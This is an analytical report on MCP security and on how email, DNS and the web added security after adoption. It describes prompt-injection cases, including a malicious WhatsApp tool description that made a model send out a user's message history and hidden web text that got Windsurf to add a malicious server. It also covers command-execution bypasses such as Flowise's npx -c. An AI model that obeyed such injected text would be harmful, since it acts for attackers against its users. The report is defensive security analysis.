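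A long wait to remove a feature from a standard is less dangerous when the feature is optional. A company can already switch off dynamic registration at its own login service, although assistants that rely on it will no longer be able to register. Adding a missing protection, such as issuer validation, is harder because both sides have to support it. Delays in releasing new protections therefore seem more harmful than delays in removing old features.

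Extensions can shorten that delay because they don't have to wait for a new version of the core specification. Enterprise-Managed Authorization became stable in June, before the July release. But an extension protects only the clients and servers that support it.

### Urgent flaws

The Model Context Protocol deprecation policy allows faster removal when a feature presents an "active security risk". This requires a published security advisory or documented attacks, and no way to make the feature safe without removing it. The core maintainers must approve the shorter deprecation period, which must still last at least 90 days.

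Even then, the release calendar could make the wait longer. The 90 days start when a release marks the feature as deprecated, and a later release removes it. If the maintainers deprecated a dangerous feature in March 2027, the 90 days would end in late June, but the next scheduled release would be in September. They would have to publish an extra revision to remove it sooner.

Issuing an advisory is also harder for a specification than for a product. When a product has a flaw, its maker can publish an advisory and a fix, and the flaw normally gets a number in the public CVE catalogue. A protocol flaw can get a number too, as in 2023, when CVE-2023-44487 covered a way to overload web servers through HTTP/2 that affected many companies' software. But if developers can follow a specification and still be safe, the catalogue's rules generally call for a separate number for each vulnerable product.

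Many of MCP's protections are recommendations, not requirements. If a developer leaves out a recommended sandbox, the product is less safe and may be assigned a CVE number, while the specification stays the same. Requiring the sandbox might have prevented the mistake in every product.

Someone who finds a flaw in MCP itself can report it privately through the project's repository or to the maintainers, according to a copy of the Model Context Protocol communication page. The maintainers can publish an advisory from that repository. An outside body that coordinates reports across vendors, such as the CERT Coordination Center, can also publish one, and MCP's policy doesn't specify whose advisory counts. But the core maintainers decide whether to speed up removal, and outsiders can't force a change that the maintainers consider unnecessary. For example, the maintainers refused to change how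 clients start local servers.

During an emergency, most users would therefore depend on fixes to products and SDKs, which developers can release without waiting for a new specification.

### What conformance tests enforce

Since 2026, a SEP that changes MCP's observable behaviour can't become final without a conformance test. The author or another contributor must list every "must" and "should" in the proposal and match each one to a check or a documented reason for not testing it. The reference implementation then has to pass the checks.

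A test of issuer validation, for example, could send a client a login response from the wrong service and check whether the client discards the code. Tests are less useful for protections that don't appear in the messages, because a server can send correct replies while running without a sandbox. The rules don't require tests for proposals that only recommend ways to harden an implementation.

The tests put the most pressure on official SDKs. Those in the top tier must mark deprecated features in their code, and can lose that status if they repeatedly fail to. The SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# are in that tier. A developer who writes an MCP server without an official SDK gets no such warning, and might learn of a removal only when a client stops working.

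The SEP process doesn't require the operator of a file server to run the tests or publish the results. The company could make passing the tests a condition of its contract with the vendor. It should also test the server with a token issued for a different service, to confirm that the vendor has included the audience check.

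## How email, DNS and the web added security after adoption

Securing email, the domain name system (DNS) and the web required huge numbers of independent operators to adopt a fix, and most of those operators had no contract with the people the fix would protect. A company that wants one vendor to check its tokens can require this in a contract.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares this history with agent protocols, and the US National Security Agency has likewise compared MCP with early web protocols. The paper traces the internet's security problems to its origins as a small, closed network whose mostly academic users trusted each other. In November 1988, a self-replicating program written by the student Robert Morris disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those online. Email and DNS were established by then, and the web, which came later,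 had the same main omission.

### Email and the forged sender

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which carries email between servers, dates from the early 1980s. It originally had no encryption and no way to check who had sent a message. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sender addresses on each email. Servers use the envelope address, while the recipient usually sees only the "From" address. An attacker could put the employee's address in the "From" line and write to her accountant without accessing the company's systems.

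STARTTLS, which the IETF published in 1999, added encryption between servers:

1. The sending server connects without encryption.
2. The receiving server lists its features, including `STARTTLS` if it supports encryption.
3. The sending server requests encryption, and both switch to TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic.

An attacker on the network between two mail servers can delete `STARTTLS` from the list of features the receiving server offers. The sending server then assumes the other doesn't support encryption and delivers the message in plain text. More generally, while an old and a new protocol coexist, an attacker can force the use of the weaker one by pretending not to understand the stronger (Thaler, 2017, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, RFC 8170).

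STARTTLS also needs support at both ends, and Google acknowledged in its *Transparency Report* in 2014 that "Gmail can't do it alone". Public pressure on large providers helped. The digital-rights group EFF (2014) began rating them, and the encrypted share of mail between Gmail and other providers rose from 33% to 58% within months. Gmail has required senders to use TLS since February 2024, according to Suped's *What are the recent changes to Google's bulk sender guidelines?* This requirement doesn't stop the downgrade, because an attacker can accept the message in plain text and then forward it to Gmail over an encrypted connection.

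A later standard, MTA-STS, lets a domain publish a policy requiring incoming mail to arrive encrypted, but it works only if the sending server looks up the policy. PowerDMARC (2026), a vendor, found MTA-STS on 1.7% of the hundreds of US domains it sampled.

Authenticating the sender took three more standards. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), from 2006, a domain's owner lists in DNS the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), from 2007, the sending server signs each message. Neither has to match the address that the recipient sees. DMARC, which the IETF first published in 2015, adds that link:

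DMARC pass = (SPF pass ∧ SPF domain matches "From") ∨ (DKIM pass ∧ DKIM domain matches "From")

Suppose the attacker sends the forged message from `attacker.example`, with correct SPF and DKIM records for that domain. Both older checks pass, but neither domain matches `company.example`, so DMARC fails. What happens next depends partly on a record that the company publishes in DNS:

```text
v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@company.example
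```

Here the company asks receivers to reject messages that fail the check and to send it reports. It could instead choose `quarantine`, which usually puts the message in the spam folder, or `none`, which requests no action. Receivers may ignore the request, and some legitimate mail fails the check (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). Mailing lists that alter messages are a common cause. A cautious domain owner therefore starts with `none`, uses the reports to find forgotten mail systems, and tightens the policy later.

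### What the bulk-sender rules achieved

Länge and colleagues report that measurements before 2019 put DMARC adoption below 5%. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending either of them 5,000 or more messages a day would have to authenticate their mail. The rules took effect in stages from February 2024, and Google said it would not enforce the DMARC requirement before June 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections.

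These companies could insist on the rules because they handle mail for so many recipients. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of popular domains that accept email. Google credits the rules with a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

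But the rules accept `p=none`, and many domain owners have done no more than that. Chenard (2026), in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, scanned the most popular domains, while DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covered a much wider set:

| Scan | Domains | Publish DMARC | Publishers that request quarantine or rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
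| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 most popular | 58.1% | 64.0% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | 458,467 domains | 46.9% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% |

Berezin counts a domain only if its policy covers all its mail, so the last column isn't perfectly comparable. Even among Chenard's popular domains, only about 37% both publish a record and request action against forgeries. The most common record in Berezin's data, used by 58,064 domains, is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. It doesn't block forged messages, and it has no address for reports, so the owner doesn't learn of them. Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules increased publication but not enforcement.

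The IETF moved DMARC onto its Standards Track on May 20, 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). By then, the large mailbox providers had done more to increase DMARC's adoption than standards status was likely to.

### DNS and the forged answer

DNS turns a name such as `files.example` into a numeric address. A resolver, often run by an internet provider, looks up names for many users and stores the answers for a while. The original protocol had no signatures, so the resolver accepted the first reply that appeared to match its question. An attacker whose forged reply arrived before the genuine one could send all those users to the wrong machine.

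The main obstacle to forging a DNS reply was a 16-bit number that the reply had to copy from the query, which gave a blind guess a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. If the genuine answer arrived first, the attacker also had to wait, because the resolver stored that answer and didn't send the query again until it expired.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker makes the resolver look up a series of names that don't exist, such as `1.bank.example` and `2.bank.example`. Each name triggers a new question and gives the attacker another chance to guess. The forged replies also name the attacker's machine as the authority for `bank.example`, so one correct guess can capture the entire domain.

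Software makers released a coordinated patch that July. It made resolvers send each question from a random network port, which the attacker also had to guess:

2¹⁶ numbers × about 2¹⁶ ports ≈ 4 billion combinations

An operator could install this patch without anyone else's help, and it immediately protected that operator's users. It made forgery much harder but didn't authenticate the answer.

DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) authenticate DNS answers. The operators of the DNS root sign a record that identifies the key of each top-level domain, such as `.com`. That domain's operator does the same for the names registered under it, and each owner signs their own addresses. A resolver that starts with the root's public key can follow the signatures down to the final answer. The IETF published the current design in 2005, but the root had no signature until 2010.

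DNSSEC protects users only when domain owners sign their records and resolver operators validate the signatures. In 2025, validation reached 36% and secure delegation, the share of domains with a signed link from the level above, reached 7%, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), by Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen on the APNIC Blog. Huston (2025) explains in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* that APNIC's validation figure counts users whose resolvers validate, not resolvers or signed names, though articles often quote it as the adoption rate.

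If users looked up all domains equally often, and signed domains were spread evenly among them, DNSSEC would protect

0.36 × 0.07 ≈ 2.5%

of lookups. Real traffic concentrates on a few popular names, so the true share could be quite different, but the calculation shows why neither figure is enough by itself.

A few large companies can raise the validation figure quickly. SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* attributes an earlier period of growth mainly to a small number of Asian internet providers. Signing has no such shortcut, although a company that manages many domains can sign them in bulk. An article on CircleID argues that domain owners may not sign, even if they think DNSSEC is useful, because it is still too hard to turn on and maintain.

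### The web and the unencrypted page

The web's protocol, HTTP, also began without encryption. Anyone on the network path could read or change a page, and the first published version, HTTP/1.0, let browsers send passwords in clear text. Netscape developed an encryption layer in the 1990s. The IETF turned it into TLS in 1999 and published HTTPS (HTTP over TLS) in 2000.

For years, HTTPS was used mostly by sites that handled payments, where card-industry rules required it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute its slow spread elsewhere to cost and difficulty. A site needed a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms that the site controls its domain. Certificates cost money, and even skilled administrators struggled to install them. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default.

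Three changes then made HTTPS normal. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in 2015, issued free certificates and automated most of the work. Browsers began to warn users about insecure sites. The US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. The changes overlapped, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

Google's measurements show that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page visits in its Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, depending on the operating system (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). Growth has since levelled off. Much of the remainder consists of visits to private addresses, such as a home router's, which are hard for any authority to certify because many networks use the same address for different machines.

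The remaining insecure visits still matter because an attacker needs only one to redirect a user. Many sites use HTTP just to forward visitors to HTTPS, which leaves the first step open to attack, much as STARTTLS does. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome 154, scheduled for October 2026, would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. This policy would have interrupted people constantly in 2015, but when Google tested it on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

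### Why HTTPS spread further than DNSSEC

Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) contrasts DNSSEC validation of about 35% with HTTPS on more than 95% of web traffic. The two percentages measure different things, but DNSSEC is still less widely deployed than HTTPS, and the gap looks even wider if DNSSEC is measured by signed domains.

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, known as RFC 5218, offer a good explanation. From a series of case studies, they conclude that a protocol spreads most easily when the people who must deploy it also gain the most from it. It also helps if early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. Applied to the three retrofits, their factors look like this:

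| | HTTPS | DNSSEC | DMARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | Site owner | Domain owner and resolver operator | Domain owner and mail receiver |
| Who gains | Visitors and the site owner | Users of validating resolvers, and the domain owner | Recipients and the owner whose name attackers forge |
| Can one side start alone? | Yes, because browsers already support it | Signing helps only where resolvers validate | Yes, because large receivers already check |
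| Who can insist? | Browser makers | Nobody with comparable influence over signing | Large mailbox providers |

A site owner who turned on HTTPS protected nearly every visitor immediately, but owners with nothing confidential to protect had little reason to do so at first. Free certificates lowered the cost, and browser warnings gave these owners a reason to adopt HTTPS, because visitors who saw a warning might leave.

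The benefit of signing a domain with DNSSEC is less certain. The owner has to maintain keys and signatures, and if a signature expires, validating resolvers reject the domain's answers. People who use those resolvers then can't reach the site, while people whose resolvers ignore DNSSEC still can. Validation is also risky for resolver operators, because customers who can't reach a site may blame them for the domain owner's mistake.

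Resolver operators also can't pressure domain owners the way browser makers pressured website owners. If they refused unsigned domains, they would cut their customers off from most of the internet. Browser makers couldn't have blocked HTTP in 2015 either, but they could start with a small label in the address bar and make it more prominent as HTTPS spread. A resolver normally can't show such a label because it returns only an answer or an error to other software.

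HTTPS also reduced the need for DNSSEC. If a forged DNS answer sends the employee's browser to an attacker's server, that server normally lacks a certificate for the real domain, so the browser warns her. An attacker who can fool the certificate authority's own DNS lookups may still get a certificate, but for many site owners HTTPS covers enough of the risk to make DNSSEC easy to postpone.

### Conditions for a successful retrofit

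The best time to replace an insecure protocol is while it has few users. On January 1, 1983, the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, shut off its old communication protocol and moved everyone to TCP/IP. Thaler calls this kind of switch a "flag day" and considers it impractical or even impossible once many independent parties are involved.

The alternative is to run both versions for a time, but Thaler warns that the longer they coexist, the more people may deploy the old one. He recommends that a transition plan explain each party's incentives, define its phases and give a way to measure progress. Support for the old version could end on a fixed date or once its use falls below a set level. STARTTLS left ordinary SMTP in place with no end date, whereas MCP's release rules at least let maintainers remove a deprecated feature after a minimum period.

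Companies may also hesitate to adopt a stricter rule first if it could drive customers to a rival. Thaler credits the Internet Society with getting competitors to switch on IPv6, the newer internet address system, during the same period. Google and Yahoo's joint announcement probably helped in a similar way, since bulk senders couldn't avoid the rule by favouring one of them.

Security requirements also have to be strict enough to provide protection. Chrome measures whether a page actually arrived over HTTPS, but the mailbox providers required only a DMARC record, which may do nothing to stop forgeries. A rule that every MCP server must offer OAuth could fail in the same way if operators added a login page but left out the audience check.

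According to Thaler and Aboba, security had little influence on whether a protocol initially succeeded. Attackers often ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking, so early popularity is poor evidence of safety. Thaler and Aboba also found that flawed protocols could still thrive if their designers had left room for later fixes. But as DNSSEC shows, people may have no reason to install a fix even when the protocol allows for one.

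### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Agent protocols are in some respects easier to secure than earlier protocols were. Remote MCP servers and A2A agents can use TLS, web certificates and OAuth from the start, so their designers don't have to invent encryption or wait for a certificate system. A small number of assistants and coding tools also account for much of the protocols' use. If the companies behind those products blocked servers that failed a security test, operators would have a strong reason to comply, much as websites did when Chrome began showing warnings.

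Bucknall and colleagues propose measures modelled on the spread of HTTPS: free tools to scan and certify MCP servers, development kits that warn users about uncertified servers, and certification requirements from large companies or government agencies. DigiCert's *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise* presents email authentication as a model for trust between agents. DMARC combines identity checks, published policies and reports, which could help a company discover who is impersonating its agent. However, its low enforcement rates are a reason to make the strict policy the default.

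But agent protocols may have less time to add security. Researchers had identified more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. Bucknall and colleagues also cite a study that found a flaw related to dynamic client registration, which MCP is now phasing out, in 96.6% of the remote MCP servers with authorization that it examined.

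The larger difference is that the three retrofits authenticate a server or sender, or protect data in transit. None had to stop the recipient from obeying the text it received. If the supplier emails a hidden instruction from its own domain, SPF, DKIM and DMARC can all pass, DNSSEC can correctly identify the mail server's address, and TLS can deliver the instruction unchanged. Herr and Levine explicitly exclude content analysis from DMARC and note that a pass doesn't make a message safe.

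The nearest parallel is phishing, in which a message tricks a person into giving away a password or money. Email authentication blocks some forged senders, but a criminal can still register a similar-looking domain and pass every check. Bucknall and colleagues add that people's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, while developers update AI models every few months. An update can make a model more resistant or introduce a new weakness, so the remaining risk is harder to predict.

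HTTPS had a working design for more than a decade before browser makers began to press for its use. Prompt injection has no known complete fix, so even if the large AI companies agreed to require one, nobody could yet specify what servers and clients would have to install.

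## Was agent protocol security added too late?

Critics often say that agent protocols, like email, DNS and the web, gained security only after people had come to depend on them. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* quotes Merritt Baer, chief security officer of Enkrypt AI, who said in January 2026 that MCP shipped with "insecure defaults", like every major protocol before it. She wanted authentication and least privilege "from day one".

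The criticism that security was added too late combines three claims: security features came after adoption, the delay caused harm, and an earlier design would have prevented that harm. Dates can settle the first claim. The second requires evidence of actual incidents. Even a serious breach doesn't prove the third, because a login or a signature might not have stopped it.

### MCP's growth beside its security features

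| Date | Adoption | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Anthropic launches MCP | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | OpenAI adopts MCP | Optional OAuth framework |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to the Linux Foundation | Client metadata documents recommended |
| July 2026 | More than 400 million SDK downloads a month | Issuer validation required, protocol sessions removed |

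MCP had no authorization framework for its first four months, and it spread quickly in that time. At a conference in April 2026, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk estimated that MCP became a household name among developers in 13 weeks, while the software-packaging system Docker took about 13 months. Counted from MCP's launch, those 13 weeks ended in late February 2025, a month before the first framework.

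Most of the use came later, though. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads quadrupled during 2026, which implies roughly 100 million at the start of the year. By then the specification required clients to name the server each token was for.

Issuer validation was more clearly added late. The IETF published the underlying standard in 2022, two years before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) existed, but MCP clients didn't have to make the check until July 2026. The MCP post on the release candidate calls the check a "low-cost mitigation" and says the attack it prevents is more common where one client connects to many servers, as in MCP.

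The claim that security was added too late therefore holds for MCP. It fits the other protocols less well, because A2A launched with established web logins and ANP's designers started with identity. However, both projects strengthened their signatures later.

### The NSA's complaints and the July release

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) finds that MCP's spread has "outpaced the development of its security model". It attributes this to a flexible, underspecified design that left developers to define safe use themselves.

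The agency was describing the November 2025 revision. MCP's maintainers locked the text of the next one on May 21, so the July release was probably not a response to the report, but it did address some of the same problems:

| NSA complaint | What changed in July 2026 | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers can hijack sessions | The protocol no longer has sessions | Servers must protect their own state handles |
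| No required rules for token expiry or revocation | Guidance on requesting refresh tokens | Login services still choose the lifetimes |
| No way to exchange role-based permissions | Gateways can apply rules to tool names in headers | Each operator defines its own roles |
| A trusted server can gain abilities without new approval | Tool lists state how long they stay fresh | Clients need not ask again when a list changes |
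| Missing or minimal audit logs | Standard names for tracing fields | Operators decide what to record |
| Weak validation of structured data | Tools can define more precise schemas | Developers have to write and enforce them |
| Exhaustion of server resources | Gateways can limit requests by tool name | Operators set the limits |

Removing sessions is the most complete fix, but Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* argues that it moved the hijacking risk to state handles instead of ending it. Descope, which sells login software, worries that developers will overlook handles because one such as a shopping-cart number doesn't look like a credential.

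Before the July revision, the protocol supplied an identifier when a server sent a user to an outside login page. The documentation for the C# and Go SDKs showed developers reusing it as OAuth's `state` value, which stops an attacker from inserting their own login response into someone else's session. The revision removed that identifier, so developers now also have to make each server generate, store and check its own `state` value.

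The release improved tracing more than accountability. With standard field names, an investigator could follow the employee's request from her assistant to the file server and on to the storage service behind it, but each operator still has to record the trace. The NSA's wider criticism, that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", therefore still applies.

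The maintainers had already given their view of MCP's security at the April conference. In Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Nick Cooper of OpenAI said security and authentication had been among the most actively changing parts of the specification over the previous year. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft added that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". The panel expected companies to put gateways, policy systems and identity controls around MCP.

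The frequent changes Cooper points to show that the maintainers were paying attention, but also that the early versions left a lot to fix. McCaffrey's argument is convincing for sandboxes and company policies, which a message format can't enforce. It is weaker for issuer validation, because a shared protocol is meant to coordinate what clients and login services do.

### The command that runs before it fails

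The sharpest dispute is about local servers. To start one, an application gives MCP's SDK a command and its arguments, as in this Python example:

```python
StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["file_server.py"]
)
```

The SDK runs the command through the operating system. If the program is not an MCP server, the application gets an error, but only after the program has run. Anyone who can change `command` can therefore run any program with the application's rights.

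The company OX Security noticed this while testing GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users configure their own MCP servers. The team first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, but traced the behaviour to MCP's official SDKs. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026), the company reports ten CVEs and says its researchers ran commands on six live services.

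OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVE numbers. The Hacker News (2026) adds five that other researchers had reported separately over the previous year, including flaws in the Cursor code editor and the chat application LibreChat.

### What an attacker must already control

An attacker has to control the command or its arguments. On the employee's laptop, these usually come from a configuration file in her own account. Someone who can edit that file can probably run programs as her anyway, so the SDK gives them little they didn't already have.

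When a service is hosted, a user may be able to run commands on someone else's machine. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a local server with a command of their choice. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* counted more than 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet. The settings page of Letta, an agent platform, offered only remote servers, but OX Security's researchers logged in as ordinary users, changed the outgoing web request to ask for a local server, and ran a command on Letta's production machines. Letta has since patched its own service.

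In both cases, the developers had let people edit a server's configuration without meaning to let them run programs on the machine. The SDK lets anyone who can edit that configuration run programs, and the developers seem not to have realized this.

The coding assistant Windsurf was vulnerable even though it ran on the user's own computer. Hidden text on a web page could make it add a malicious server to its configuration file, and the server's command then ran without a click. According to the advisory, other coding assistants needed at least one approval from the user. That approval may offer little protection if the user can't see what the edit will run.

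### Where the figure of 200,000 comes from

OX's announcement says that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable, without giving a method. VentureBeat reports that the researchers found about 7,000 servers at public addresses with the local transport active and extrapolated from there. That implies

200,000 / 7,000 ≈ 29

instances in total for every one they could see. The ratio may be right, but OX's announcement offers nothing to support it.

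The count of 7,000 is also flawed, because an active local transport doesn't show that a stranger can set the command. A server that always starts the same program would be counted even though it isn't open to this attack. The announcement's 150 million downloads are an even weaker measure of how many systems are exposed.

Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after reading the research, says the technical finding is narrower than the headline suggests. OX ran commands on the six live services, which is much better evidence than the estimate.

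### Anthropic's reply and OX's proposed fixes

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic told OX that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That reasoning applies to the attack on a coding assistant that asks first, but not to the attack on LangFlow, where the attacker adds the server.

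Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with local-server adapters nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026. ITPro reports that the policy makes developers responsible for securing their code. Model Context Protocol's security policy likewise classes attacks between a local client and its server as intended behaviour, not vulnerabilities.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX wanted:

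- replacing free-form commands with manifests, files that describe each permitted server
- blocking high-risk programs by default
- a "dangerous mode" setting that developers must turn on before using variable arguments
- signed manifests from verified developers in MCP marketplaces

The best defense of Anthropic is that the transport exists to start whatever program the user chooses. VentureBeat explains that restricting it would either break this function or move the attack into the program itself. A software developer commenting below Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* likewise says that an attacker who supplies both the command and the server can use a harmless-looking command and put the malicious code in the server. The risk was also public. Cantina notes that MCP's own guidance treats local setup as a way to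 run arbitrary code.

OX's research gives Anthropic another argument, because it shows how a default list of safe program names in the SDK could fail. The agent builder Flowise already allowed only certain commands, including `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages. The researchers bypassed Flowise's list in one step by passing `npx` the `-c` argument, which runs any other command.

The strongest argument for OX's position is that the developers of a dozen products made the same mistake, including some who had tried to prevent it. Carter Rees of the software company Reputation told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control". If thousands of developers must each notice that a configuration field can run programs, some will miss it.

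The "dangerous mode" setting would be a modest improvement. An SDK can't detect whether a command came from the developer's code or from a stranger's web form, so every desktop application that reads commands from a user's file would have to turn the setting on. Other developers might then copy the line that enables it without thinking.

OX also suggested letting developers register complete commands in advance and limiting users to those. Letta could have registered no commands, which would have stopped the attack on it. Desktop applications could opt out and keep using the transport. Anthropic is right that no filter makes an untrusted configuration safe, but that is a poor reason to reject this default, because it would keep outsiders from writing the command at all.

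### Did the delay cause harm?

*A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) lists nine incidents between April and October 2025. All nine happened after MCP added an authorization framework, so none can be blamed simply on the lack of one.

| Incident | Cause |
| --- | --- |
| WhatsApp message theft (demonstration) | Malicious tool description |
| GitHub private data leak (demonstration) | Prompt injection and a token with broad access |
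| Asana data visible to other customers | Faulty access checks |
| MCP Inspector, a testing tool | No login on a local service that could run commands |
| mcp-remote, a login connector | Login address passed to the command shell |
| Anthropic's file server | Faulty limits on which folders it could open |
| Fake Postmark mail server | Malicious package |
| Smithery hosting service | Build settings that exposed the host's credentials |
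| Figma connector | User input passed to the command shell |

Most of these cases, which Maheshwar calls breaches, were flaws that researchers found or demonstrated. The clearest attack on real users was the fake Postmark server, which sent its author a blind copy of every email it handled. The Asana bug could have exposed customers' projects to other companies.

The MCP Inspector flaw comes closest to supporting the claim that security was added too late, because a login would have blocked strangers. But Inspector was a developer's tool on a local machine, which MCP's OAuth framework was not designed to protect. The mcp-remote flaw is evidence against the claim, because adding authorization created the opportunity for this serious mistake. The program, which had more than 437,000 downloads, helped local clients log in to remote servers, and a malicious server could send it a login address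 that contained a command.

Ordinary coding errors also dominate a larger sample. The security company TrendAI analysed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code and found that most of the exploitable flaws were database injection, remote code execution or access to files outside the permitted folder. However, searching code for flaws is bound to favour coding errors, and it may miss a server whose operator left out the login.

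A list of known incidents has a similar weakness. If somebody copied files from an MCP server that had no login or proper logs, the owner might never find out. The public record shows that people deployed MCP unsafely and that some of them were harmed, but not that they would have been safer if MCP's authorization rules had arrived a few months earlier.

### Would an earlier design have prevented it?

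In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user had connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and an attacker's server. The attacker's tool description contained instructions to send the user's message history to another number, and the model followed them using the genuine server. The attacker's server could have passed any login check, because the user had connected the agent to that exact server.

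In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an April 2025 Hacker News discussion, an Invariant Labs researcher posting as lbeurerkellner argued that MCP's problem was a special form of indirect prompt injection rather than poor isolation between servers. In this form, one server's text changes how the agent uses another server. He didn't discuss authentication, but his argument applies to it just as well.

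Another participant objected that a local MCP server can read a user's keys without tricking a model. Others replied that prompt injection also works for a remote company, which can reach the user's computer only through her agent.

Someone else proposed a strict separation between the user's instructions and outside text. The Invariant researcher doubted this would work for a useful agent. For example, an agent asked to install a software library has to read and follow the library's documentation. If he is right, MCP's designers could not have removed the problem in 2024 by adding another field to the protocol.

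A rule that clients must ask for approval again when a description changes could have made the WhatsApp attack harder. According to the NSA, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after the second use. A new approval request would have given the user a chance to notice the change, but it would not have helped against a description that was malicious from the beginning.

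A2A and ANP started with identity checks, so they are a partial test of whether doing so prevents harm. These checks don't stop injected text. Neither protocol has a public record of incidents like MCP's, but far fewer people use them, so the lack of such a record is weak evidence of how well their identity checks work.

An earlier authorization framework for MCP might also have been a bad one. The March 2025 framework recommended dynamic client registration, which the maintainers have since deprecated, and they didn't separate the MCP server from the login service until June. The same people would probably have made the same choices four months earlier. Adopting more of what OAuth already offered, such as issuer validation, would have helped more. Issuer validation would have prevented mix-up attacks from the start, although none of Maheshwar's nine incidents involved one.

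Baer's other remedy, least privilege, would have prevented more of the known problems than authentication would have. LiteLLM and Bisheng, two of the products in OX's advisory, required a login, but logged-in users could still run commands on the server. A mandatory sandbox would have limited the damage in those two products and in several of Maheshwar's cases.

A sandbox would not have stopped the fake Postmark server, which needed permission to send email and used that permission to copy messages to its author. Preventing that would have required the mail service to refuse any recipient the user hadn't approved.
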